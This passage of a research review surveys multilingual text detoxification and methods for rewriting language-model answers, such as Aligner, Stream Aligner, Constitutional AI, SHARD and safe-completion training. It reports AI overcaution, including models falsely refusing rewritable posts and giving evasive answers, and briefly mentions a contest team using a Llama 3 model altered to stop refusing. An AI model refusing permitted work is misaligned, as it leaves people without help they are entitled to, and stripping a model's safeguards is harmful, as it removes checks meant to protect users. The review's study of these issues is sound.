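The leading entries in TextDetox 2024 included both prompted and trained models. According to *HF_Detox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Farid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), human raters put the team SomethingAwful first, with a joint score of 0.774. The team prompted a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, altered so that it wouldn't refuse, with ten examples in each language. It used a fine-tuned model only for Amharic.

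SmurfCat ranked second in the human evaluation, with a score of 0.741, and first in the automatic evaluation. It fine-tuned mT0-XL and then applied odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which trains a model to give better outputs a higher probability than worse ones. The third-place team in the human evaluation also fine-tuned an mT0 model and scored 0.723.

### The 2025 contest

In 2025 Dementieva and colleagues used an mT0-XL model trained with ORPO as one of the baselines, the simple systems that contestants tried to beat. Another baseline was GPT-4 with a basic prompt. The final round had 26 entries. The table gives average joint scores from the 2025 formula and from the trained judge, and shows the six languages without human training pairs separately.

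| | Formula, 9 languages with pairs | Judge, same 9 | Formula, 6 languages without pairs | Judge, same 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.854 | 0.822 | 0.847 | 0.783 |
| Dang and D'Elia: trained Gemma 3 | 0.685 | 0.798 | 0.643 | 0.720 |
| MetaDetox: prompted DeepSeek | 0.685 | 0.812 | 0.609 | 0.691 |
| Farid and colleagues: prompted GPT-4o-mini | 0.636 | 0.768 | 0.578 | 0.718 |
| mT0 baseline: trained | 0.675 | 0.768 | 0.572 | 0.641 |
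| GPT-4 baseline: prompted | 0.637 | 0.715 | 0.579 | 0.662 |
| Deletion of listed words | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.525 |

Dang and D'Elia came first under the formula in the nine languages, 0.0002 ahead of MetaDetox. Dang and D'Elia used the references to pick their outputs, so this lead is not evidence that training beats prompting. Two other teams finished above the mT0 baseline, both by less than 0.002.

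Dementieva and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two baselines that prompting alone appears insufficient and that the task needs fine-tuning or more advanced prompting. MetaDetox came first under the judge without any fine-tuning. It prompted DeepSeek with examples, asked it to reason step by step, had it write several rewrites in different styles, and picked one based on similarity and toxicity. A single basic prompt to GPT-4 was clearly not enough, but careful prompting and selecting among several outputs matched the best trained system.

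### Formula and judge

Several prompted models ranked higher under the judge. Farid and colleagues rose from ninth among the teams to joint fourth in the nine languages, and from eighth to third in the other six. They used a single prompt instructing GPT-4o-mini to find the toxic words, think of neutral synonyms, substitute them and check the result. They also tried to fine-tune the model through OpenAI's service, but the company's policy on harmful content prevented this.

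The difference was even greater for OpenAI's o3-mini, another prompted baseline. Its English score under the formula was 0.688, below the best entry's 0.742, but under the judge it tied for first with 0.893. The likely reason is that the formula relies on human references. Systems trained on ParaDetox learn to make the same small edits as its writers, so their wording tends to match the references. A prompted model may produce a good phrase that none of the annotators used.

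One weakness of the judge is that it was trained on human ratings from the nine older languages but none from the six new ones. In Hebrew, it scored the human references at only 0.528, lower than ten of the teams. A fault in the judge or the references seems a more likely explanation than ten systems writing better Hebrew than people.

### Languages without training pairs

The trained mT0 baseline lost much of its advantage in the six new languages. Dementieva and colleagues write that GPT-4 clearly outperformed it, but the two were nearly tied under the formula, with GPT-4 averaging 0.579 and mT0 0.572. GPT-4 scored much higher in Hebrew (0.513 against 0.415), and mT0 scored much higher in Tatar (0.580 against 0.468). They scored nearly the same in Italian, possibly because mT0 was trained on Spanish pairs.

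Dang and D'Elia led by more here, perhaps because they had translated training pairs into all six languages. They came first in every language except Tatar, where the best entry used the mT0 baseline and a list of Tatar words to replace, and scored 0.617.

In Hinglish, copying the input unchanged scored 0.419, higher than mT0 (0.351) or GPT-4 (0.333). Those two baselines may have damaged the text, but the formula still isn't a good guide for Hinglish, because it scores untouched insults above two attempts to remove them.

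One baseline translated each text into English, rewrote it with the BART model trained on ParaDetox, and translated the result back. It scored 0.342 in the six new languages, worse than the 0.482 for unchanged copies. Each translation can lose some meaning, and slang and insults are particularly hard to translate.

### Naming the toxic words

A developer who has no training pairs in a language may still have a list of its swear words. In *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) checked each input for words in such lists. They added any matches to the prompt, with instructions to remove those words and keep the meaning and style similar. Their plain prompt only told the model to detoxify the sentence.

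Without any fine-tuning, the second prompt raised GPT-3.5's average joint score over 15 languages from 0.15 to 0.32 and GPT-4.1-mini's from 0.33 to 0.41. These scores use ChrF for fluency, so they look low next to the 2025 contest's scores. But the second prompt changes two things, and the request to keep the meaning may account for much of the gain. GPT-4.1-mini's removal score fell from 0.82 to 0.74, while its similarity to the source rose from 0.74 to 0.85. A fairer test would have asked the model to keep the meaning and style in both prompts.

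Fine-tuned models gained less. The best, a version of the multilingual model Aya-101, went from 0.42 to 0.45 when the prompts listed the toxic words during both training and testing. Its score rose by about the same amount in the six languages without training pairs, from 0.37 to 0.40. Scores were higher in French (0.65) and Italian (0.63) than in most of the training languages, and lowest in Hinglish (0.15). A word list can easily miss Hinglish insults because writers spell them in many ways.

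Two entries in the 2025 contest also marked toxic words, with less success. Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, put tags around toxic words in the text itself and trained the mT0 baseline further on the tagged sentences. If a classifier still labeled the rewrite toxic, the system rewrote it again. It scored 0.612 in the nine languages, below the 0.675 of the model it was built on. The extra training included artificial sentences made by inserting swear words into templates, so the tags may not have caused the lower score.

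The other entry masked the words and gave GPT-4o-mini both the masked and the original sentence. In English it scored 0.583 under the formula, while the same model scored 0.726 with Farid and colleagues' prompt. In the six new languages it scored slightly higher than theirs, 0.595 against 0.578. Pointing out the words seems more useful when the model is worse at recognizing the language's insults.

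### A specialised system for Tatar

Tatar text is hard to detoxify because even the strongest general models were trained on relatively little Tatar. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* describes a rewriter built for the language. The researchers fine-tuned a translation model for Russian and Tatar, used it to translate Russian pairs into Tatar, and trained three versions of mT0-XL on different parts of the translated data. Each version generates 60 rewrites of a sentence, and the system chooses one of the 180 based on neutrality and similarity to the source.

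The table gives joint scores on the contest's Tatar sentences and on 701 new ones that native speakers rewrote for the study.

| | Contest sentences | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Tatoxa | 0.695 | 0.680 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.636 | 0.653 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.604 | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.562 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.539 | 0.642 |
| Deletion of listed words | 0.579 | 0.585 |

Tatoxa's lead on the new sentences is small, and Tatoxa had an unfair advantage. It seems to choose among its 180 rewrites with the same classifier and similarity model that the test uses for scoring, while the general models had no selection step. MetaDetox's results suggest that such a step would have helped them. Newer general models have also come out since, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a specialised Tatar system is still worth building.

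The same researchers tested which languages help with Tatar. They took an mT0 model already trained on the task, trained it on 400 more pairs from one language at a time, and tested it on the new Tatar sentences. Tatar pairs gave a joint score of 0.560 and French pairs 0.557. Russian pairs gave only 0.490, although Tatar borrows many of its swear words from Russian. English pairs gave 0.479. Adding more pairs raised scores up to about 5,000 Russian or 7,000 English pairs, after which scores levelled off or fell.

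According to the paper's abstract, transfer from other languages works significantly worse than training on Tatar, but the French result doesn't fit this. The researchers suggest that the model had seen many French instructions in its original training, and that its earlier training on Russian pairs may have made it harder to improve with more Russian pairs. If so, the best language to borrow pairs from depends on the model's earlier training as well as on how closely the languages are related, and a developer would have to test several languages.

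## Rewriting the answers of a language model

An assistant's answer is usually longer than the sentences in detoxification corpora, and it responds to a question that the rewriter can also read. If a user asks, for example, whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine and the assistant replies "Yes, that should be fine", a toxicity classifier will not flag the reply, and the rewriter can tell that it may be dangerous only by reading the question.

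A rewriter also has more freedom with an assistant's answer than with a forum comment. A rewritten comment must keep the commenter's opinion, but an answer is meant to help the user, so the rewriter can reasonably add a warning, fix a mistake or replace bad advice. Developers therefore mostly compare the original and rewritten answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and seldom measure how similar they are. A high score doesn't show that the rewriter kept the sound parts of the original, because a completely new answer could score just as well.

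### Aligner

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained a small model to correct the answers of other models. Each training example is a triple: a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Several open models, including versions of Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2, answered about 27,000 questions.
2. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revised the answers according to written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They left an answer unchanged if it already met the principles.
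3. The small model practised copying, on triples whose "corrected" answer was identical to the original.
4. It then trained on the triples with real corrections.

The loss is the same as for training on parallel pairs, but the model also sees the question. The copying exercise teaches the model to leave a good answer unchanged and helped most with 10,000 to 50,000 examples. Ji and colleagues also found a direction in the model's internal activations that controls how much it edits. Pushing the activations one way made the model copy the answer, and pushing them the other way made it change more, roughly in proportion to the push.

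Aligner reads the question and the generator's answer, then writes the version that the user sees. Like other rewriters, it can rewrite the output of closed models, and the resources needed to train it don't depend on the size of the generator. Ji and colleagues estimate that training a generator with 70 billion parameters directly would take 11 to 22 times the resources of training an Aligner with 7 billion.

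They tested the same Aligner behind 11 generators. GPT-4 compared each corrected answer with the original, and people checked its judgments. The score is

(wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties),

so 60 wins, 20 losses and 20 ties give 40%. Below are results for the 7-billion-parameter Aligner, averaged over two sets of questions about harmful subjects.

| Generator | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
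|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +17.5% | +26.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | +8.9% | +8.2% |
| Claude 2 | +63.9% | +36.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | +36.6% | +58.9% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | −0.7% | +3.3% |
| Average of all 11 | +21.9% | +23.8% |

On questions where an answer could do harm, the gain in helpfulness is 21.9%. The average gain of 68.9% given in the paper's abstract comes from two other tests, on empathetic conversation and on summarising dialogues.

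Six of the 11 models whose answers Aligner rewrote had also supplied original answers for its training set, so they don't test whether Aligner works on answers from unfamiliar models. GPT-4 wrote some of the training corrections and also judged the results, so it may have favoured answers in its own style. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 supplied neither original answers nor corrections for the training set, and Aligner improved the answers of both, though by very different amounts. It improved Claude 2's answers most in helpfulness, probably because it added information to overcautious ones. Aligner barely improved the answers of Llama2-70B-Chat, which already had extensive safety training.

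Ji and colleagues also used a set of questions that invite common misconceptions to check whether the corrections introduced falsehoods. Reliability rose by 4% on average, but fell by about 1% when the corrector rewrote GPT-4's answers. All the models that wrote the original answers date from 2023 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a small corrector could improve a current model's answers.

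### One sentence at a time

Aligner can only start once the answer is complete. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) makes corrections while the answer is being written. The generator writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the generator continues from the corrected text. If the generator agrees in the first sentence to help with something dangerous and the corrector changes that sentence, the generator is less likely to continue that way.

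With Stream Aligner, the user can read the first sentence while the system is still working on the second. Aligner took ten times as long to produce its first token. Stream Aligner also took 80% as long per token, because the small corrector, which is faster than the generator, wrote more of the text. But unlike Aligner, Stream Aligner needs a generator that can continue from text another model has edited.

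With a corrector of only 2 billion parameters behind Llama2-70B-Chat, Lou and colleagues report gains of 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, compared with 21.3% and 7.2% for Aligner. They calculated these scores in the same way as Ji and colleagues, with GPT-4 as the judge. Both gains come from one point in the process, though, which the paper labels round 7, and the other rounds look quite different:

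| Round | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 46.9 | 63.2 | 76.1 | 62.7 | 41.2 | 17.5 | 9.9 |
| Harmlessness | −30.6 | −29.2 | 9.7 | −13.0 | 36.0 | 25.0 | 22.2 |

Before round 7, the corrected answers were usually more harmful than the originals. After round 7, helpfulness fell steeply. Lou and colleagues attribute the fall to answers becoming too long, and some of the fluctuation to unstable evaluation. Reporting the round with the best harmlessness score overstates the system's performance, because a developer would have to choose the number of corrections in advance.

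### Correctors inside the generator

A separate rewriter also has to process the whole conversation, because it can't use the intermediate results that the generator has already stored for every token. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS*, avoided this second pass by building the correctors as adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the generator itself. An adapter switches on only after a particular sequence of tokens, so the results stored for everything before that sequence remain usable.

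One adapter acts as a router that reads the answer and selects one of six correctors, for profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence or general harm. The router's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) for choosing the right category was above 80%. The delay before the first token stayed constant as a conversation grew, whereas with ordinary adapters it increased with every turn.

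The evidence for the corrections is weaker. Two language models compared the corrected answers with the originals, and IBM's Granite models did about as well without the special training as with it. The training data may be part of the reason. Campbell and colleagues took questions from existing datasets that had both a safe and an unsafe answer, and used the safe answer as the "correction" of the unsafe one. These pairs train a model to answer the question differently, but include no examples of keeping the good parts of a flawed answer.

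The router also picks only one corrector per answer, so an answer that is both violent and prejudiced is corrected for only one of these problems. The time saving disappears if the adapters run behind a different generator, and Aligner's main attraction was that it could work with different generators.

### Critique and revision

The generator can also be trained on rewritten answers, so that it needs no rewriter when it answers users. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on answers that Aligner had corrected, and it gained 14.0% in helpfulness and 63.7% in harmlessness over the original model. Using Aligner to correct the original model's answers had given gains of 36.6% and 58.9%, so fine-tuning kept the benefit in harmlessness but lost more than half of the benefit in helpfulness.

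The idea is older than Aligner. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a model correct its own answers. They were trying to fix a fault in an earlier Anthropic assistant, which had learned to give evasive answers because the crowd workers who rated it rewarded them. Their procedure began with a model trained only to be helpful:

1. The model answers a prompt that someone wrote to provoke a harmful response.
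2. It receives a written principle and criticises its answer in light of it.
3. It rewrites the answer to remove the faults it has named.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times, with a randomly chosen principle each time.
5. A pretrained model learns to give the final revision directly in response to the original prompt.

In their example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The critique is that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The revision advises the user against breaking in, for the same reasons. The revision is not a paraphrase, because it gives the opposite advice, but no paraphrase of the first answer would have been acceptable.

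Repeated revision made the answers progressively less harmful, and writing a critique first worked better than revising directly. The first stage of training was fine-tuning on the revisions. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and its preferences provided a reward for further training. Crowd workers preferred the finished assistant to earlier ones trained on human judgments of harm. Bai and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the second stage, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the result.

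### Self-reflective detoxification

Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, apply a similar idea to toxic language. A model first answers 8,000 prompts from ToxiGen, the collection of machine-written attacks on groups, and marks any expressions in its own answers that it considers toxic. The most frequent ones form its signal list, usually of 50 entries. The model then writes continuations of other ToxiGen prompts under supervision:

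1. A program compares each new word with the signal list. If there is no match, the model keeps writing.
2. If there is a match, the model judges whether the text is actually toxic.
3. If it is, the model rewrites the text and continues from the clean version.
4. The program saves the toxic text and its rewrite as a pair.

The signal list saves computation, since the model doesn't have to judge its text after every word. The pairs then train the same model through direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the rewrite and lowers that of the toxic text. If w is the rewrite, l the toxic text, π the model in training and π₀ the original model, the loss is

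L = −log σ(β [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))]).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds to the difference. At the start, π equals π₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the rewrite and halving the probability of the toxic text reduces the loss to 0.22.

Zhang and colleagues trained four models on pairs from 20,000 prompts and tested them on 4,000 others. For comparison, they trained the same models on ParaDetox and on the pairs from *DetoxLLM*. These are the shares of outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5:

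| | Before training | ParaDetox pairs | DetoxLLM pairs | Own rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

The models' own rewrites worked best in every case, and accuracy on a general knowledge test didn't fall. However, those rewrites came from the same kind of prompts as the toxicity test, unlike the other two sets, so familiarity may explain some of the advantage. ToxiGen also consists mostly of implicit attacks, which Perspective often misses. The most toxic output of each model still scored at least 90% after training.

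At most 0.02% of the saved rewrites were counted as toxic, but the trained models produced toxic text for 8% to 22% of the test prompts. A model that can clean up a sentence when asked doesn't necessarily learn to avoid writing it. Keeping the rewriting step at run time might therefore give cleaner results than training, though the 0.02% excludes any toxic text that the signal list or the model's own judgment missed.

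The rewrites were also less similar to their sources than human ones, averaging 0.79 compared with 0.93 in ParaDetox. This matters less here than when rewriting forum posts, because the goal is to improve the generator and nobody needs to preserve the toxic continuation.

### SHARD

The unwanted part of an answer can also be an unnecessary refusal. Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SHARD*, train models to replace refusals and vague warnings with useful, harmless information. The method has four steps:

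1. The model rewrites the user's prompt, removing harmful details and assuming that the user has a legitimate need.
2. It rewrites its own first answer to meet that need.
3. A judge, Gemma 4 31B, compares the two answers. The program keeps the new one only if the judge finds it more helpful.
4. The model learns to give the new answer in response to the original prompt.

The first step follows written guidelines that draw on moral philosophy, including John Stuart Mill's principle that only harm to others justifies restricting someone's freedom. Before the procedure, Llama 3.1 8B refused to describe the typical fashion of people of a certain race because of the risk of stereotyping. Afterward, it gave a cultural overview with suitable caveats.

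Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 27B's rewritten answers beat its original answers in 70% of comparisons on one set of sensitive prompts and lost in 4%. Mistral 7B's rewritten answers won 23% and lost 55%, because the model mostly repeated its first response and ignored the new prompt. Fine-tuning worked for five of the seven models but not for the two from Mistral. Llama 3.1 8B did best, winning 90% of comparisons against the version before fine-tuning and losing 9%. When it was trained instead on answers written by a much larger Qwen model, it won 83% and lost 16%.

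Manoranjan and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure to see which mattered. Removing the rewritten prompt hardly changed the results for Qwen3.5 27B, but removing the rewritten answer reduced wins on the same set from 69% to 21%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from having a draft to improve. The benefit was also concentrated on prompts that sounded dangerous. The new answers won 63% of comparisons and lost 21% on explicitly harmful prompts, while wins and losses were both 32% on harmless ones.

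The filter in step 3 checks only helpfulness, so it wouldn't reject an answer that was more helpful but also more harmful. This seems to have been rare in the tests. Before fine-tuning, the judge found the two versions equally harmless in more than 90% of comparisons for every model, and a separate safety classifier rated 91.5% to 100% of SHARD's answers safe. Gemma's judgments of helpfulness matched those of human raters in only about three quarters of a small sample. Manoranjan and colleagues say the method should not be a product's only safeguard.

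### Asking the model to correct itself

The simplest option is to ask a model to improve its answer, perhaps several times, without any training. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) did this with Zephyr-7B, a model built on Mistral 7B, in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. In each round, they added a general instruction, such as a request to avoid stereotypes, to the conversation so far. Toxicity fell over successive rounds and settled within about six rounds on average. On multiple-choice questions about social bias, the first round was enough.

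Further rounds changed little, so the process has a natural stopping point. But it doesn't protect the conversation from bad instructions. When Liu and colleagues inserted an immoral instruction after several good ones, the model's internal representation immediately became more toxic.

Ji and colleagues compared Aligner with two kinds of prompted self-correction, one using the critique and revision prompts from *Constitutional AI*. Averaged over the four generators they tested, the results were:

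| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI prompts | +11.1% | +17.2% |
| Self-critique | +21.1% | +7.3% |
| Aligner (7 billion parameters) | +21.8% | +28.5% |

Much of Aligner's lead over self-correction in harmlessness comes from one weak model, an Alpaca, which judged its own answers poorly. GPT-4's helpfulness improved more when it criticised its own answers (27%) than when Aligner corrected them (17%), although Aligner made it less harmful. Self-correction depends on the model's ability, so it has probably become more competitive as models have improved.

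### Safe completions

OpenAI's safe-completion training is meant to produce an acceptable answer the first time. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* begins with a weakness of refusal training, which teaches a model to judge the user's intent. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details in response to a dry engineering question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused when the same request sounded slightly more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the figures even for the dry version and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

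The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to reason about a written safety policy and choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. The second stage uses rewards, like the training of rewriters described earlier, and the reward for each answer is

r = h × s.

Here h and s are scores from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and safety. A detailed recipe for a weapon might have h = 0.95 and s = 0, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and a safe partial answer with h = 0.6 gets 0.6. Explaining a refusal or suggesting an alternative can also raise h, so the reward favors these responses over a bare refusal.

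To isolate the effect of the method, OpenAI trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. Human reviewers judged both models' answers to requests about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 had a similar lead over o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

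The remaining failures were also milder. Among GPT-5's unsafe answers to questions about biological risks, 15% could have led to moderate or serious harm, compared with 43% for o3. The controlled experiment did find that safety fell slightly on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, but OpenAI thinks the additional failures were mostly less serious ones.

OpenAI compared safe completions with refusals but tested neither against a rewriter. Other researchers are working on intermediate approaches. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps a model's decision to refuse but adjusts its internal activations so that the refusal includes explanations and constructive alternatives. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) trains a model to delete its last few tokens when they break a safety rule and then continue, so the model can correct its answer without a second model or a complete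 draft.

### Cost, visibility and missed content

These methods differ in the resources they use for each answer, whether anyone can inspect the original, and what the user receives if the correction fails.

| | Extra work per answer | Original answer | If a correction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligner | One rewrite by a small model | Available in full | The user gets the original fault |
| Stream Aligner | One correction per sentence | Available only in pieces | The fault stays and affects later sentences |
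| Repeated self-correction | One full answer per round | Every draft available | The user gets the last draft |
| Training on rewrites | None | None at run time | No later step catches it |
| Safe completions | No separate rewriting | None | No later step catches it |

A rewriter adds little computation if it is much smaller than the generator. The computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter rewriter adds about 10% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter generator when their answers are the same length. Six rounds of self-correction by the generator would add about 600%. The delay is a bigger drawback, since a user of Aligner sees nothing until the first answer is complete.

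An operator who uses a rewriter can store both the original and the rewritten answers and see what changed. Comparing them can show that the generator often gives bad advice on a certain subject, or that the rewriter is spoiling good answers. A model trained on rewrites or safe completions leaves no such record, so a developer has to find its faults by testing it. Users normally see only the rewritten answer and can't tell what it replaced.

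A rewriter that has learned to copy good answers will also copy a bad one if it doesn't detect the problem. Placing it after a generator with its own safety training gives the system two chances to avoid a fault. If 2% of the generator's answers are harmful and the rewriter misses a fifth of them, 0.4% reach the user. In practice the rewriter may miss most of them, because the faults that survive safety training may be the hardest to detect. The risk is greatest when a model corrects itself, as in SHARD and self-reflective detoxification, because it may not detect a fault that it also failed to avoid.

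### Use in products

Commercial software can already alter a model's answers. Documentation from Databricks describes guardrails that either block a request or "sanitize" its content, and that can check both the user's input and the model's response. Another mode only records what the guardrail finds, so an operator can test it before use. TrueFoundry offers a "mutate" mode that rewrites data. TrueFoundry finishes checking a model's output before releasing the response, so users wait longer.

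Neither company describes a model that, like Aligner, was trained to paraphrase answers. A limited search found no 2026 report of such a model in a deployed product, but companies don't always disclose how they process answers before showing them to users.

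## What rewriting loses, leaves in and adds

Some texts, such as a forum post that is only an insult, have no meaning left to keep once the unwanted content is removed. Most toxic texts have something worth keeping, but rewriting them usually loses some of their force or detail. A rewriter can also leave the hostility in place or add things the writer never said.

### Texts that cannot be rewritten

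The people who built the 2025 TextDetox test sets had to discard many texts. For the French set, Dementieva and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B rejected about 50% of the highly toxic Reddit sentences as impossible to detoxify, compared with 22% of the moderately toxic ones. The Japanese annotator considered 3,488 sentences from an anonymous discussion site to obtain 600 pairs. Most of the rest were toxic throughout, and some weren't toxic.

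*Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* reports an even larger loss in building its Chinese dataset, *ToxiRewriteCN*. An initial filter removed hate speech and attacks on groups, leaving 5,132 texts that seemed suitable for rewriting. Annotators correcting the machine drafts then discarded 2,856 of these as too toxic and 709 as not toxic. About two thirds of the texts they considered toxic were therefore too toxic to rewrite, even though the filter was meant to exclude such cases.

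These figures depend on where the texts came from and who judged whether they could be rewritten, and the French figures rest on one model's judgment. They therefore don't show how much toxic text in general is impossible to rewrite.

A model's refusal is even weaker evidence that a text can't be rewritten. When GPT-4o-mini kept refusing some hateful posts, Yuan and colleagues left them out of their corpus because they thought the posts might be meaningless or impossible to clean. But Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) found in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* that models also refuse texts that people can rewrite. They asked nine models to detoxify posts from three English collections and counted both outright refusals and rewrites with added moral advice. On ParaDetox, whose posts people had already rewritten, the rates ranged from 4% to 20%. On HateXplain, whose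 posts often name social groups, the highest rate was 32%.

The models refused posts on some subjects more often than others. Posts about nationality were 1.63 times as common among the refusals as in the full data, posts about religion 1.49 times and posts about political ideology 1.36 times. Only about 20% of the refused HateXplain posts contained a swear word. A rewriter built on one of these models would therefore help less often with arguments about immigration or religion, where a platform might need it most. The nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse less.

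### What to return instead

Parallel corpora leave out texts that the people writing the rewrites skipped, so every training input has an acceptable rewrite and the model never learns to decline. Given "You are all vermin", it might produce "I disagree with all of you", which is polite but expresses an opinion that the original doesn't. DetoxLLM's detector, which warns when a rewrite changes the meaning, is one of the few attempts to deal with this.

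When a rewriter finds nothing to keep in a text, the best response depends on where the rewriter is used. If the text is a draft, the rewriter can notify the writer and suggest no wording. A chatbot's operator can replace the answer with a new one, a developer cleaning training data can drop the text, and a platform can hide a published post.

A rewriter could also return a description, such as "This comment insults the other users." Models sometimes do this unprompted. *AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite 10,500 harmful Arabic posts, and treated outputs that described a post from the outside as invalid and regenerated them. That makes sense for a collection of paraphrases, but for a reader who wants to know what happened in a thread, a clearly labelled description may be more useful than a false paraphrase.

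### Lost detail and intensity

Even careful human rewrites rarely leave everything else unchanged. These are Qwen2.5 72B's full ratings of how well the French rewrites kept their content:

| Judgment | Share of rewrites |
|---|---|
| Same content | 10.8% |
| Slight change in tone | 61.6% |
| Reduced emotional intensity | 24.3% |
| Content not fully preserved | 3.0% |
| Content not preserved | 0.3% |

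The linguist who wrote the rewrites kept nearly all the factual content, so most of the loss was in tone. A slight change in tone is hard to distinguish from reduced intensity, and Dementieva and colleagues report no human check of these ratings. Still, a model trained to imitate such rewrites will learn to lower the intensity too.

Models often lose some of a text's meaning along with its tone. The prompt printed in *Text Detoxification* includes several example rewrites for a model to imitate. In one, a sentence accusing the Catholic Church of welcoming unrepentant rapists more readily than married gay people becomes "The church is full of unrighteous people". The rewrite drops the criticism of whom the church accepts and condemns its members in general. The prompt also lists "politically sensitive material" among the things to remove, which makes it hard for a model to keep political criticism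 intact.

Rewriting sometimes removes almost all of the meaning. Dang and D'Elia's system was one of the contest's best by the automatic scores, but when they read 150 of its rewrites in each of the 15 contest languages, they found that roughly 30% of the Amharic ones were ungrammatical or meaningless.

### Whether anger is part of the meaning

Suppose a customer writes to a shop, "Where's my damn parcel, you useless idiots? It's two weeks late!" One rewrite is "Where is my parcel? Two weeks late is ridiculous!" Another is "Could you kindly let me know when my parcel might arrive?" Both remove the insult, but only the first shows that the customer is angry.

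The argument for keeping the anger is that it carries information. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* uses a similar example, in which an overly polite rewrite leads a customer service agent to misunderstand the complaint. In 100 comparisons, annotators chose the rewrite that kept the tone 79 times and the polite one 21 times. They judged which version better preserved the user's intent while removing toxicity, so the result is weak evidence of which version the recipient would rather read.

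Models had difficulty striking this balance. The table gives results for five of the 17 models tested on the Chinese dataset. A classifier labelled each rewrite toxic, neutral or polite, where "neutral" means the rewrite removed the toxicity without becoming overly polite.

| Model | Toxic words removed | Rewrites rated toxic | Neutral | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 18% | 67% | 15% |
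| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 31% | 62% | 7% |
| o1 | 94% | 39% | 57% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83% | 35% | 43% | 22% |

The models whose rewrites seldom became polite, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also produced more rewrites that the classifier still labeled toxic. Some of these may be angry but not abusive, since a classifier can mislabel anger as abuse. All five models are from early 2025 or before.

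By contrast, *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) treats emotional intensity as the unwanted content. Its system, meant to protect consumers from emotionally charged text, has GPT-4.1-mini replace sensational words with neutral ones while keeping every fact, name and number. A headline such as "Fury as greedy bank axes 40 branches" might become "Bank closes 40 branches". A second mode also adds a sentence of background to help the reader take the news calmly.

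Both positions are reasonable because the rewriters serve different people. A tool that passes on someone's complaint should keep the anger, since the complaint is theirs, but a tool that a reader has chosen for calmer news can remove it, as long as the reader knows. Even then, the reader loses some information, such as whether people were furious about the closures.

Telling a model to keep the emotion may not be enough. El-Haj's instructions asked the model to keep the original sentiment and stance, but posts rewritten in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, lost much of their negativity. Three classifiers rated 72% to 75% of the original posts negative, compared with 49% to 60% of the rewritten ones. For posts rewritten in the Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian dialects, the share stayed between 65% and 74%, so the formal register may account for much of the drop.

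In a human-written Arabic corpus, the share of negative texts fell by only one to two percentage points after rewriting, but only 10% of the source texts were negative. Relative to its starting level, the negative share fell by 11% to 24% in the human rewrites and by 20% to 32% in the models' formal rewrites. The models still softened the texts more, but the difference is smaller than it looks in percentage points.

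El-Haj warns that detoxification can weaken a speaker's stance, sanitise legitimate political expression and remove evidence of abuse. If a platform shows a harassed user only the rewritten messages and deletes the originals, the user has nothing to report. The platform can easily avoid this by keeping the originals.

### The surrounding conversation

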